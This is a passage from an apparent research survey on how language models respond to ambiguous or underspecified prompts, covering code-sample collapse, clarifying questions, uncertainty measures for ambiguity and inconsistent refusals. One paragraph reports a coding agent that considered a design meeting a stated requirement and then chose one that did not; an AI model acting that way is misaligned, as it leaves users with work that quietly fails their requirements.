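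Jia and colleagues also encountered the failure that Richter and Papadakis later measured. One task asks for a function that removes "repeating" connections from a graph. This can mean deleting every connection that appears more than once, or keeping the first copy and deleting the rest. All 20 programs from DeepSeek-V3 kept the first copy, even though the description contained an example of the other behaviour. Entropy was zero, so ClarifyGPT's rule would have treated the description as clear. SpecFix detected the problem only because the programs failed the example, and many everyday requests do not include an example.

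### How often all the programs behave alike

To find out how common this is, Richter and Papadakis sampled up to 25 programs per task from three models at a temperature of 0.8. They used Larbi and colleagues' ambiguous, incomplete and contradictory versions of 378 MBPP+ tasks, and Akli and colleagues' underspecified versions of 164 HumanEval+ tasks and 182 LiveCodeBench problems. The LiveCodeBench problems all appeared after the models' training data ended, so the models could not have memorised the solutions. In the main experiment, Richter and Papadakis ran the programs on the benchmarks' own test inputs. A task counted as semantically collapsed if all its programs gave the same outputs, and as detrimentally collapsed if those programs also failed the tests.

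Underspecified prompts produced more disagreement on average. Incoherence rose by a factor of 2.79, which Richter and Papadakis illustrate with Claude Sonnet 4.5. But on many tasks the programs never disagreed. After ten samples, between 50% and 73% of the underspecified MBPP tasks had collapsed, depending on the model and the type of flaw. The table gives the share of collapsed tasks after 10 and 25 samples.

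| Model | Ambiguous MBPP, 10 | Ambiguous MBPP, 25 | HumanEval, 10 | HumanEval, 25 | LiveCodeBench, 10 | LiveCodeBench, 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 59.8% | 52.6% | 86.6% | 82.3% | 50.0% | 43.4% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 50.3% | 43.9% | 76.2% | 70.1% | 53.3% | 48.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 73.0% | 23.8% | 89.6% | 42.7% | 44.5% | 43.4% |

The table leaves out incomplete and contradictory MBPP prompts because two models' published results for them look unreliable. GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B have identical pass rates on incomplete prompts at all four sample sizes, and nearly identical ones on contradictory prompts. Two different models would rarely match this closely, so a copying error seems likely. Claude's figures do not have this problem. After ten samples, 66.1% of its incomplete tasks and 64.6% of its contradictory tasks had collapsed.

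ClarifyGPT's rule would therefore have flagged between 27% and 50% of the deliberately ambiguous tasks after ten samples. In the ClarifyGPT experiment, the same rule flagged 33% of the edited original tasks with GPT-4. The comparison is loose because the models, test inputs and number of samples differed, but it suggests that disagreement between samples does not distinguish vague descriptions from ordinary ones very well.

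More samples did not make up for the missing information either. With 25 attempts at each task, Claude produced at least one correct program for 52.1% of the ambiguous tasks, compared with 85.2% of the originals.

### When agreement was right and when it was wrong

Collapse is harmless if the programs agree on what the task's author wanted. Detrimental collapse affected 23% to 55% of the underspecified MBPP tasks. Richter and Papadakis report two different ranges for the original tasks, 10% to 11% in one place and 10% to 16% in another.

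Their figures for GPT-4.1-mini can be used to divide the underspecified tasks into four groups. The shares below are approximate because they combine collapse rates with pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten programs passes.

| Result of ten programs | Ambiguous MBPP | HumanEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| All behave alike and pass | 27% | 65% | 21% |
| All behave alike and fail | 23% | 11% | 32% |
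| Behave differently, at least one passes | 19% | 13% | 12% |
| Behave differently, none passes | 31% | 11% | 35% |

When all ten programs agreed, they were right on about 54% of the ambiguous MBPP tasks, 86% of the HumanEval tasks and 40% of the LiveCodeBench problems. The HumanEval prompts contain examples that make up for some of the missing information, which probably explains the high figure.

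On clear tasks, agreement can be much stronger evidence. In *LLMs as a Jury* (2026), four models each wrote a program for the original HumanEval+ tasks. All four programs behaved alike on 147 of the 164 tasks, and they passed the tests on 95% of these, which leaves about seven tasks where all four models agreed and were wrong. On the 17 tasks where the models split, the most common behaviour passed only 53% of the time.

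When all ten of GPT-4.1-mini's programs for an MBPP task failed, they were less likely to behave alike if the task description was ambiguous. With the original descriptions, no program passed on about 18% of tasks, and the ten programs behaved alike on roughly 60% of those. With the ambiguous descriptions, no program passed on 54% of tasks, and the programs behaved alike on only about 40% of those. Detrimental collapse still became more common, because the model failed far more tasks. On HumanEval, the share of failed tasks on which the programs behaved alike rose from about 40% to 50% with ambiguous descriptions, but the 40% figure is based on only about a dozen tasks.

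A better way of choosing among the samples would not have helped with either kind of failure, since none of the samples was correct. *Semantic Voting* (2026) found the same limit on well-specified benchmarks. On average, its selection methods chose an incorrect program over a correct one on only 1.5% to 2.7% of tasks. In all other failures, the model had not written a correct program.

### Sample size, temperature and cost

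Larger samples uncover some of the hidden disagreement. Richter and Papadakis measured this with GPT-4.1-mini on the original descriptions.

| Setting | MBPP, detrimental collapse | LiveCodeBench, detrimental collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 5 samples, temperature 0.8 | 19.6% | 52.2% |
| 10 samples, temperature 0.8 | 11.1% | 32.4% |
| 25 samples, temperature 0.8 | 8.5% | 26.4% |
| 10 samples, temperature 0.2 | 15.1% | 38.5% |
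| 10 samples, temperature 1.0 | 10.3% | 30.1% |

Raising the temperature costs nothing but has little effect above 0.6 on MBPP. Taking more samples raised the cost of running Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the 378 MBPP tasks from about $13 with ten samples per task to $33 with 25. By the formula given earlier, reducing the chance of an unseen behaviour to below 1% takes about 300 samples per task, which would cost $391, or just over a dollar for each short function. Researchers have been using fewer samples as models have become more expensive. According to Richter and Papadakis, the ClarifyGPT experiments used 25 samples, and later studies by other groups used ten and then five.

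As described earlier, a tool that generates its own test inputs usually misses more of the disagreement.

Sample size alone does not easily explain why Qwen3-32B's collapse rate falls so steeply between 10 and 25 samples. If a task's most common behaviour has probability m, the chance that ten independent programs all match is at most m⁹, and the chance that 25 all match is at least m²⁵. A collapse rate of 73.0% after ten samples therefore implies a rate of at least 0.73^(25/9), or about 42%, after 25. Differences between tasks can only raise this minimum, but the published rate after 25 samples is 23.8%. On HumanEval, the minimum is about 74% and the published rate is 42.7%.

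Gaps this large are unlikely to be chance, so Qwen's samples were probably not independent draws under constant conditions. Richter and Papadakis mention that a provider's caching could make answers too uniform, and they spread their requests over different sessions and access keys to limit this. Some samples may still have been more alike than others. The 25-sample results for Claude and GPT-4.1-mini are more reliable.

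### Why clarifying questions miss a shared mistake

Richter and Papadakis also simulated conversations in the style of ClarifyGPT. GPT-4.1-mini wrote the programs and the questions, and another language model, which knew the intended program, played the user. Whenever the sampled programs fell into more than one cluster, GPT-4.1-mini asked a question, added the answer to the description and sampled again. The conversation ended when all the programs behaved alike.

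On the ambiguous MBPP tasks, the pass rate rose from 36.4% to 46.8% after one question and to 51.3% after about four. This was still 24.5 points below the 75.8% that the model achieved with the original descriptions. On HumanEval the questions nearly closed the gap, raising the pass rate from 71.4% to 82.9%, compared with 84.1% for the originals. (The published results for incomplete MBPP prompts repeat the final figures for ambiguous ones exactly, so they are best ignored.)

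The four groups in the earlier table help explain the remaining gap on ambiguous MBPP tasks. On half of the tasks, the programs agreed from the start and the model asked no questions, and the result was wrong on 23% of all tasks. On the other half, the model asked at least one question and ended with a correct program on about 24% of all tasks and a wrong one on about 26%. Tasks where the model asked nothing therefore account for slightly less than half of the final failures, and the rest are tasks where its questions did not lead to the intended program.

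Such questions can miss a mistake that all the programs share, because they come from differences among the model's own programs. For example, the altered MBPP task about the volume of a prism describes a "three-sided form stretched across a distance". Suppose every program calculates the area of a triangle, but some reject negative lengths and others accept them. The programs form two clusters, so the model asks about negative lengths. The user answers correctly, the next programs all treat negative lengths the same way, and the tool returns a function that still ignores the distance. A real user might notice the mistake and mention it, but the simulated user only answered questions.

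Jia and colleagues found that clarifying questions lowered the pass rate from 10% to zero on the task about swapping cases and replacing vowels. They used a version of ClarifyGPT that answers its own questions from the examples in the description. Four of its five questions were unrelated to the differences between the programs, and its answer to the fifth was inconclusive.

In Richter and Papadakis's simulation, detrimental collapse rose from 23.0% to 37.3% after one question and to 48.7% by the end. The conversations stop only when all the programs agree, so every remaining failure counts as detrimental collapse at that point, and 48.7% is the share of tasks that did not pass. The rise therefore does not mean that the questions made the programs less correct, but the user does lose the disagreement that might have served as a warning.

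When a description leaves a decision open, the tests that a model writes from it often leave that decision open too. Mitsui had three models write 600 sets of tests for 40 tasks that each leave one decision open. In 42.7% of the sets, no test distinguished the two acceptable programs. Formal specifications can also repeat a program's error. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLM-Generated Code via Semantic Triangulation* (2025) describes a LiveCodeBench problem for which a model wrote a program and, separately, a condition that the output must satisfy. Both contained the same error, so the program appeared to be correct.

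Mitsui instead creates the disagreement on purpose. The model lists the decisions that a description leaves open. For each one, it writes two programs that differ only in that decision and looks for an input on which they give different results. The user then picks the preferred result. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 each found an input that separated the two acceptable programs on 37 of the 40 tasks. The method does not need the model's default choice to vary between samples. However, only 37% to 40% of the decisions it found were the one Mitsui had left open, so a user might have to settle several minor decisions before reaching an important one. A language model also drafted the tasks, so they may favour decisions that models easily recognise.

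### Misreading, difficulty or a faulty test

A model that writes the same wrong program every time may still have read the description correctly. On LiveCodeBench, 18% to 32% of the original problems showed detrimental collapse, meaning that the samples agreed on a wrong program. Underspecifying the descriptions left this rate unchanged or slightly lower, and the pass rate for a single program fell by only 2 to 3 points. The difficulty of the problems is therefore a more likely cause than vagueness, since all the samples may use the same plausible but faulty algorithm.

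The alterations to LiveCodeBench may also have been too mild to test the effect of underspecification. For *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed information from 419 LiveCodeBench problems by hand, and two annotators checked that it could not be recovered from the remaining text. Pass rates were 7.8 to 19.8 points lower than with the full descriptions, even though the models could ask for the missing information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.29 questions per problem, while the annotators had marked about 1.65 missing details. Missing information can therefore lower pass rates on LiveCodeBench, but Fang and colleagues collected only one answer per problem, at temperature zero, so they did not measure whether repeated answers would agree.

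Even this careful editing produced some doubtful cases. In one, the problem asks for the shortest palindrome that begins with a given string. The annotators deleted the example in which ABC becomes ABCBA, and the model then added the whole string in reverse, giving ABCCBA. The description still contained the word "shortest", so ABCCBA was a mistake and not a second valid reading.

The altered MBPP tasks have the opposite problem. Some of them clearly describe a different task from the original, such as the one that asks only whether two numbers differ. Ten programs that do what such a prompt asks will agree because the prompt is clear, but they fail the original tests and so count as detrimental collapse. This probably partly explains why detrimental collapse for GPT-4.1-mini was highest on contradictory prompts, at 49.7%. The rise from 11.1% to 23.0% on ambiguous prompts is a better estimate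 of the effect of ambiguity, though it probably includes some of these cases too.

Unaltered benchmark tasks can also be flawed. Richter and Papadakis list twelve from MBPP that they judged ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) examined 2,001 larger tasks, in which a model has to resolve a reported software issue. In 55% of them, reviewing models judged that the tests would reject some valid solutions, often because the tests required behaviour not mentioned in the issue. Such tests were more common among tasks that the coding model never solved (74%) than among those it sometimes solved (20%). With human labels, the figures were 61% and 21%. When a model fails a task every time, the tests may therefore be at fault.

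*TestJack* (2026), a method for checking coding benchmarks, uses this pattern to find unclear prompts. If the tests check a requirement that the prompt does not state, and most models leave it out, the method classifies the prompt as unclear. ClarifyGPT, by contrast, treats agreement as a sign that a description is clear. *TestJack* misses omissions that the tests don't reveal. It can also wrongly flag a requirement that the prompt clearly implies, if most models misread it in the same way.

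### Other models and newer ones

Average disagreement also rose in a separate set of experiments. In *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) rewrote 1,304 programming tasks to make a word, the grammar or a phrase ambiguous, or to leave out a detail. They sampled five programs per prompt and measured how often two programs from the same model passed and failed different tests. The table shows the results for the tasks based on HumanEval.

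| Model | Original descriptions | Ambiguous descriptions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 14.1% | 28.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 6.8% | 17.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder | 5.7% | 22.1% |
| Claude 3.5 | 16.8% | 21.2% |
| CodeLlama | 24.0% | 38.6% |

Disagreement increased for every model, but at least 60% of the pairs still had the same test results. These figures do not show how many tasks collapsed completely. They also understate disagreement, because two programs that fail the same test with different outputs count as matching.

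Comparing programs from different models produced more disagreement, but this disagreement was a weak sign of ambiguity. Its rate rose only from 30.6% with the original descriptions to 36.5% with the ambiguous ones. Much of it probably reflects differences in the models' ability.

All of these models are older than the ones that Richter and Papadakis used, and evidence on newer systems is less direct. In *Precedent or Intent?* (2026), coding agents added a feature to fresh copies of a small project in independent sessions. The instructions did not say whether the program should return IDs as numbers or as text. The researchers had removed the files that handled similar requests, so no existing code showed which form to return, but the project's data model still stored the IDs as integers. All four models returned numbers in more than half of their sessions. The stored format may have encouraged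 that choice, and the result is weaker than collapse, but it suggests that current models can share a default, in which case a second model would be unlikely to reveal the other option.

Disagreement may also depend on whether the model writes code or formal logic. Mitsui points to VeriMed, in which a model translated each of 64 medical device requirements into formal logic five times. Twelve of the requirements produced translations with different meanings, which Mitsui takes as a sign that logic might reveal disagreement that doesn't show up in code. But that is fewer than a fifth of the requirements, and nobody had the same model write programs from them for comparison.

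Finally, programs that agree may hide alternatives that the model considered and dropped. *Eliciting and Mitigating Specification Satisficing in Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent based on DeepSeek V4 Flash that considered a design meeting a stated requirement, then chose one that did not. The example shows that a finished program can be a poor record of the options a model considered. Because the requirement was explicit, it does not show how often models weigh several readings of a vague description.

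## Experiments with ambiguous questions and requests

Most requests to language models ask for answers in ordinary language, and many are ambiguous even when no experimenter has removed information from them. These questions are a good test of whether models detect ambiguity, and of whether a measure of uncertainty can distinguish unclear questions from those the model lacks the knowledge to answer.

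### Search queries with more than one answer

The standard collection of ambiguous questions is AmbigQA, which Sewon Min and others released in 2020. They gathered the different answers that each of a set of Google users' questions might have. One question is "What is it called when you mix up the letters of a word?" The person asking may want "anagram" for a puzzle, or "dyslexia" because they are worried about their child's reading. According to Staliūnaitė and colleagues, Min and others found ambiguity in more than half of the questions, for example because a name could refer to several things or the answer changes over time.

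Nobody knows which answer the original searcher wanted, so researchers usually accept an answer that fits any listed reading. In the tests by Staliūnaitė and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B was right on 60% of the ambiguous questions and 63% of the clear ones, and Qwen3-14B on 50% and 55%, even though this rule ought to make the ambiguous questions easier. The success rate on ambiguous questions can only be lower for users with one particular reading in mind.

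### One fact, three kinds of question

AmbigQA mixes several kinds of ambiguity, and its clear and ambiguous questions cover different subjects. Goloburda and colleagues wanted questions that differed only in the cause of the uncertainty, so they built 539 triplets from questions with several right answers. For the first version, they picked one answer at random, and GPT-5 rewrote the question so that only this answer was right. The second version asks for any one of the answers, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third version takes the first and removes a detail needed to answer it. For example, a question about the language of "the Jammu region" now refers only to "that region".

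People checked every question. Removing the right amount of information was the hardest step, because GPT-5 tended to remove too much, leaving a question such as "Who said that?", or too little, leaving one that was still answerable. The checkers edited 218 of its 592 attempts at this step and rejected 26. When GPT-5 only had to ask for any one answer, they edited 48 and rejected one.

The table shows how three models responded.

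| Model | Correct, one right answer | Correct, several right answers | Asked for clarification when information was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 68.6% | 76.3% | 3.5% (19 of 539) |
| Gemma 3 12B | 69.0% | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 64.7% | 70.5% | 0.7% (4 of 539) |

The last column counts not only clarifying questions but also responses that pointed out the problem without asking anything and responses that declined to answer. The models almost always guessed, even though a phrase like "that region" refers to something the question never mentions. But the prompt told them to reply in one short sentence and to "Provide only the answer", so a model that followed it strictly could hardly have asked for clarification, although Goloburda and colleagues describe the behaviour as uninstructed. The rates in the last column may well be higher in an ordinary chat.

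Goloburda and colleagues then compared 20 measures of uncertainty. They discarded the most uncertain answers first and tracked the accuracy of the rest. Their score, the prediction rejection ratio, is 1 if a measure orders the answers as well as possible and 0 if it does no better than chance. To test ambiguity, they mixed the clear questions with questions that had missing information, and counted a direct answer to an incomplete question as wrong. The table gives the best measure for each model.

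| Model | One right answer | Several right answers | Clear questions mixed with incomplete ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Semantic density (0.74) | Sequence entropy (0.64) | Semantic density (0.66) |
| Gemma 3 12B | CoCoA (0.62) | CoCoA (0.50) | Number of clusters (0.53) |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | CoCoA (0.58) | Token entropy (0.57) | Stated confidence (0.56) |

Semantic density and CoCoA both combine token probabilities with agreement in meaning among the samples. They work best when a question has one right answer, because low probability and disagreement then both suggest missing knowledge. When several answers are right, correct samples can disagree, so sequence entropy and token entropy, which use only probabilities, are more reliable. But if a model knows eight desert animals equally well, each has a probability of 1/8, which gives an uncertainty of log₂ 8, or 3 bits, even though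 all eight are correct.

Stated confidence is measured by showing the model its own answer and asking it to estimate the probability that the answer is right. Goloburda and colleagues conclude that this method detects ambiguity well, especially in larger models. On the mixed questions, it ranked first for Qwen and second for Gemma, but third from last for Llama, the smallest model. They tested only one model from each family, so the difference may be unrelated to size.

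For Gemma, the number of clusters was among the worst measures on questions with one right answer (0.39) but the best once incomplete questions were added (0.53). This suggests that Gemma's answers varied more when information was missing. The same measure got slightly worse for Llama and Qwen. Goloburda and colleagues observe that some models settle on a single reading of an incomplete question while others alternate between readings, so a tool that relies on disagreement among a model's answers may work for only some models.

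### Answering each reading separately

*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposed a way to distinguish ambiguity in a question from a model's lack of knowledge. The model writes several clarifications of the question, each specifying one interpretation, and answers the question several times with each clarification attached. The method attributes differences in answers between clarifications to ambiguity in the question, and differences under the same clarification to the model's uncertainty about the answer.

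In symbols, X is the question, C the clarification and Y the answer:

H(Y | X) = I(Y; C | X) + E[H(Y | X, C)]

The left side is the entropy of all the answers pooled together. The last term is the average entropy within each reading, which Hou and colleagues use to estimate missing knowledge. The middle term, mutual information, is the difference between the other two. It measures how much the answer depends on the clarification, and they use it to estimate ambiguity.

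*Fine-Grained Uncertainty Decomposition in Large Language Models* (Walha, Gruber et al., 2025) uses the question of who has won the most World Series in baseball as an example. If "who" means a team, the answer is the New York Yankees. If it means a player, the answer is Yogi Berra. If the two readings have equal weight and the model always gives these answers, half of the pooled answers are "Yankees" and half are "Berra", which gives an entropy of one bit. The answers don't vary within either reading, so the whole bit counts as ambiguity.

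If the model is less certain about players and names Joe DiMaggio in half of its answers under the player reading, the pooled shares become 50%, 25% and 25%, with an entropy of 1.5 bits. The team reading has an entropy of zero and the player reading has one bit, so the average within readings is 0.5 bits. The remaining bit is again due to ambiguity. The table adds two cases in which the model generates only one reading.

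| Readings generated | Total (bits) | Ambiguity | Missing knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team and player, both answers known | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Team and player, unsure about the player | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Team only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Player only, unsure about the player | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first row shows why the method is useful against semantic collapse. A model might answer the original question with "Yankees" every time, so repeated sampling gives a semantic entropy of zero. Clarification ensembling can still detect one bit of ambiguity, because it makes the model answer a reading of the question it would not otherwise answer.

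In the third row, the model misses the player reading, and the method rates the question as perfectly clear. In the fourth, all the uncertainty misleadingly appears to come from missing knowledge. More answers would not help in either case, because mutual information can never exceed the entropy of the clarifications, which is zero when there is only one. The method therefore moves the problem of collapse from the answers to the clarifications, where a model may do better because it is instructed to look for alternatives.

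The method makes a different error on questions with several right answers. A request to name a desert animal needs no clarification, so the method would treat variation among correct answers as missing knowledge. Hou and colleagues acknowledge that the last term estimates missing knowledge only if unclear input is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

Their formula reverses an older technique called deep ensembles, in which researchers train several models and treat disagreement between them as a sign of missing knowledge. Training many large language models would cost too much, so Hou and colleagues first approximated this by giving ChatGPT different worked examples each time. The resulting estimates of aleatoric uncertainty were nearly the same for AmbigQA's ambiguous and clear questions, so they decided to vary the question instead of the model.

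### Degrees of similarity between answers

Clarification ensembling inherits a weakness of semantic entropy, which is that two answers either mean the same or don't. Walha and colleagues keep the clarifications but replace the clusters with a continuous measure, using an entropy that John von Neumann devised for quantum physics. They convert each answer into an embedding and calculate the similarity of every pair, from 0 to 1. They then divide the table of similarities by the number of answers, find its eigenvalues λᵢ, and compute

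H = − Σ λᵢ log λᵢ

For two answers with similarity s, the eigenvalues are (1 + s)/2 and (1 − s)/2. The entropy is one bit if the answers are unrelated (s = 0) and zero if they are identical (s = 1). If s is 0.5, the eigenvalues are 0.75 and 0.25 and the entropy is 0.81 bits, whereas clustering would give either zero or one. The ambiguity of a question is again the entropy of the pooled answers minus the average entropy within each reading.

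Walha and colleagues tested this spectral method on 200 AmbigQA questions and on AmbigInst, a set of artificial instructions that Hou and colleagues created. GPT-4o wrote up to ten clarifications for each item, and the model under test gave ten answers to each clarification. The table shows the AUROC for separating ambiguous items from clear ones.

| Method | AmbigQA, Phi-4 | AmbigQA, Llama 4 Maverick | AmbigInst, Phi-4 | AmbigInst, Llama 4 Maverick |
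|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 | 0.56 |
| Clarification ensembling | 0.63 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| Spectral method | 0.69 | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.86 |

Semantic entropy performed close to chance on AmbigQA, and both clarification methods did better. It is less certain which of those two is better, because an AUROC of this size has a standard error of about 0.04 with 200 questions, half of them ambiguous, and the two methods scored almost the same with Llama 4 Maverick. The spectral method's advantage is much clearer on AmbigInst, but its artificial instructions are probably easier to clarify than AmbigQA's real search queries.

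Semantic entropy also did not use GPT-4o. Phi-4 is a much smaller model, so part of the improvement in the Phi-4 column may come from GPT-4o's skill at finding interpretations. This hardly matters for a practical tool, but it makes the scores poor evidence of what Phi-4 would detect on its own.

The extra answers also helped predict mistakes. On TriviaQA, the spectral method's total uncertainty predicted Phi-4's wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.92, compared with 0.85 for semantic entropy.

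### Finding the unclear words

Someone who learns that a question is ambiguous may still not know which part to change. *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values* (Lee, Yoon and Lee, 2026) presents ShaQ, a method that divides the ambiguity among the phrases in the prompt. A model marks the unclear phrases and writes several possible meanings for each. It then answers the prompt under every combination of meanings.

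In one of their examples, a man in a suit walks into a bank, and the question is whether he went there to make a deposit. The man could be a customer or a robber, and the bank could hold money or border a river. To illustrate the division, suppose that the four combinations are equally likely and that the answer is "yes" only for a customer at a financial bank. The probability of "yes" is then 1/4, so the entropy of the answer is 0.81 bits.

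If the user first clarifies who the man is, the average entropy falls to 0.5 bits. A robber makes the answer "no", with an entropy of zero, while a customer leaves it evenly split, with an entropy of one bit. The reduction is 0.31 bits. If the user has already clarified the bank, explaining the man removes the remaining 0.5 bits. The contribution of "the man" therefore depends on the order in which the user clarifies the phrases. The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint gain, averages over the possible orders:

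φ₁ = ½ I(Y; C₁ | X) + ½ I(Y; C₁ | X, C₂) = ½ (0.31 + 0.5) ≈ 0.41 bits

By symmetry, "the bank" also gets 0.41 bits, and before rounding the two shares add up to the total of 0.81. A simpler rule would assign each phrase the amount by which clarifying it reduces uncertainty when everything else is already clear. Each phrase would then get 0.5 bits, or 1 bit in total, which is more than the question's total uncertainty.

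ShaQ generates the meanings of each phrase independently. This is questionable in Lee and colleagues' own example, because a robber is much more likely to go to a financial bank than a riverbank.

With GPT-4 on AmbigQA, ShaQ detected ambiguity with an AUROC of 0.66, compared with 0.61 for clarification ensembling and 0.57 for semantic entropy. When GPT-5.4 mini gave and clustered the answers, ShaQ's advantage over clarification ensembling disappeared (0.64 against 0.65). ShaQ did far better on AmbiEnt, where models must decide whether one sentence follows from another and ambiguous wording can change the answer. With GPT-5.4 mini, ShaQ scored 0.78 and clarification ensembling 0.55. With two Gemini models, ShaQ scored 0.72 and 0.76, while clarification ensembling was close to 0.5. So breaking a prompt into phrases seems to help more with tricky sentences than with typical search queries.

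Lee and colleagues also had a language model simulate a user rewriting ambiguous AmbigQA questions after seeing ShaQ's scores. Average entropy fell from about 0.375 to 0.337, and the rewrites changed an average of 5.5 words. A simulated user who saw only the semantic entropy score did nearly as well, reaching 0.342 with an average of 6.5 words changed. Lower entropy is an incomplete test of a rewrite, since specifying the wrong reading of a question lowers entropy as much as specifying the right one.

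A simulated medical consultation shows how ShaQ might help a real user. ShaQ marked the words "pretty dark" in a patient's description of phlegm because they could indicate infection or blood. The doctor next asked about blood.

### Signals in the answers and inside the model

All three of these methods need a model to write out the readings. Other methods try to detect ambiguity from ordinary answers. In *Ambiguity Detection and Uncertainty Calibration for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Shi, Castellucci and colleagues (2025) repeatedly gave models a question with background text and asked for a list of all plausible answers. If the question is who first recorded "Sound of Silence", for instance, the lists should repeatedly include Simon & Garfunkel and Dami Im, who sang a song of that name at the 2016 Eurovision Song Contest. If a model simply doesn't know the answer, it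 should produce answers that rarely recur.

Shi and colleagues therefore calculated the entropy of the answers several times, leaving out more of the rare answers each time. A small classifier, trained on variations of six examples, used these values to judge whether a question was ambiguous. With Llama 2 70B, it was right on 65%, 62% and 71% of the questions in three datasets, whereas asking the model directly was about as accurate as guessing. About 58% of the questions in the first dataset are ambiguous, so a program that always answered "ambiguous" would score only about seven points lower than the classifier there. The models tested are also several generations old.

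Staliūnaitė and colleagues also tested classifiers based on the models' internal states. On AmbigQA, these detected ambiguity much better than semantic entropy, which barely detected it. Other features of the clusters, such as their number, the share of the largest one and the gap between the top two, also barely detected it. The classifiers' advantage over these features did not carry over to two other datasets, as these AUROC figures for Llama 3.1 8B show.

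| Dataset | Number of clusters | Internal state, last layer | Internal state, middle layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.56 |
| NCQA | 0.59 | 0.49 | 0.60 |

Four other models showed a similar pattern. On AmbigQA, the last layer scored between 0.71 and 0.73, well above any cluster feature. On TriviaQA its lead was 0.05 or less, and on NCQA the results were erratic.

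The data may partly explain these results. People labelled the ambiguous questions in AmbigQA, but a language model labelled those in TriviaQA, and errors in the labels would lower every score. NCQA has only 234 training questions, and they are ambiguous because the evidence conflicts, as with "Were the Middle Ages the Dark Ages?" A model might represent that kind of disagreement quite differently from a question with two readings.

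A model could represent ambiguity that its answers do not show. In *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026) point out that a model computes its token probabilities from its internal state, and that the meaning of an answer depends on the tokens. Information can be lost at each step. In their example, a very small Qwen model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong result, but its internal state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. This is a single case, and the question was not ambiguous.

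The AmbigQA result is stronger evidence, but it does not establish that the models represented two readings. Staliūnaitė and colleagues trained the classifiers on labelled questions and gave them 128 numbers per question, whereas each cluster feature was one number with no training. A classifier could learn that certain topics or types of question are often ambiguous, even if the model never represented a second reading. Staliūnaitė and colleagues included the middle layer because they expected it to reflect meaning more than wording. They also criticise an earlier study that compared ambiguous questions with clarified versions of them, since the added words could reveal which questions were ambiguous. A further check would be to train the same kind of classifier on the question text alone.

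Their results on predicting errors raise another doubt. They trained a model to estimate the probability that a question is ambiguous, and used this estimate to better predict wrong answers. For Qwen3-14B on TriviaQA, semantic entropy alone had a prediction rejection ratio of 0.64. Adding the dataset's ambiguity labels raised it to 0.67, while adding the estimated probabilities raised it to 0.76. With a much weaker uncertainty measure, the ratio stayed at 0.20 when the labels were added and rose to 0.57 when the estimates were added.

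Staliūnaitė and colleagues attribute this to a probability carrying more information than a yes-or-no label. That may be part of the reason, but it hardly explains a jump from 0.20 to 0.57 when the labels themselves made no difference. The estimate probably also reflects how hard the question is for the model. The faulty TriviaQA labels could contribute too, and the gap between labels and estimates was much smaller on AmbigQA.

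GPT-4's results in the experiment by Lee and colleagues give more direct evidence of unexpressed readings. GPT-4 did every step on AmbigQA itself, including writing the possible meanings, and this method detected ambiguity somewhat better than sampling its answers did. GPT-4 could evidently produce readings that its ordinary answers did not reveal, though this does not show that it considers them without being asked.

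### Refusals when the limits of harm are unclear

Repeated answers to a clear request can also differ because the rule that applies to it is unclear. For example, a request for the lyrics of a copyrighted song is easy to understand, but a model may provide them in some answers and refuse in others.

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered every request 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures from 0 to 1. Claude 3.5 Haiku labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests received more than one label across the 20 responses. Across the five responses at a single temperature, 5% to 12% did so at temperature 0 and 13% to 24% at temperature 1.

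Some of this variation comes from the labelling. Qwen 2.5 gave five identical responses at temperature zero to each of 154 requests, yet Claude labelled the identical responses differently for nine of those requests. A larger part of the variation comes from the distinction between refusal and partial compliance. When Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal, the average share of requests with changing labels fell from 24.9% to 11.4%.

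Larsen counted a request as unstable if fewer than 16 of its 20 responses had the same label. Of the 112 requests about copyright, 89% were unstable, compared with 22% of those about hacking, 20% of those about misinformation and none of the 15 about self-harm. Larsen suggests that refusals are least consistent where the line between harmful and harmless is ambiguous, and that training gives models clearer guidance on subjects such as self-harm.

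Larsen describes this analysis as exploratory, meant to suggest hypotheses rather than test them. The benchmark data had no usable categories, so Larsen assigned them afterwards by searching the requests for keywords. The category figures are hard to reconcile with the overall results. Going by those figures, about 132 of the copyright, hacking and misinformation requests would be unstable, but the highest overall rate Larsen reports, 14.3%, amounts to only 125 of the 876 requests. Some requests may have been counted in more than one category.

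Incomplete memorization could also explain the copyright result. A model that has memorized only part of a song or book may produce a few correct lines in one response and a summary in the next, and a judge could label these differently. The labels would then change even if the model's criteria for harm stayed the same.

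## Conversations, agents and records of real use

In ordinary use, people can add details to an unclear prompt later, and a model can ask a question or look for the missing information. Most single-prompt experiments rule this out, so they might exaggerate the harm that unclear prompts do. But performance still dropped sharply in simulated conversations, even when the user eventually supplied every detail. When given incomplete tasks, most models either rarely asked questions or asked them just as often when the task was complete.

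### Instructions that arrive in pieces

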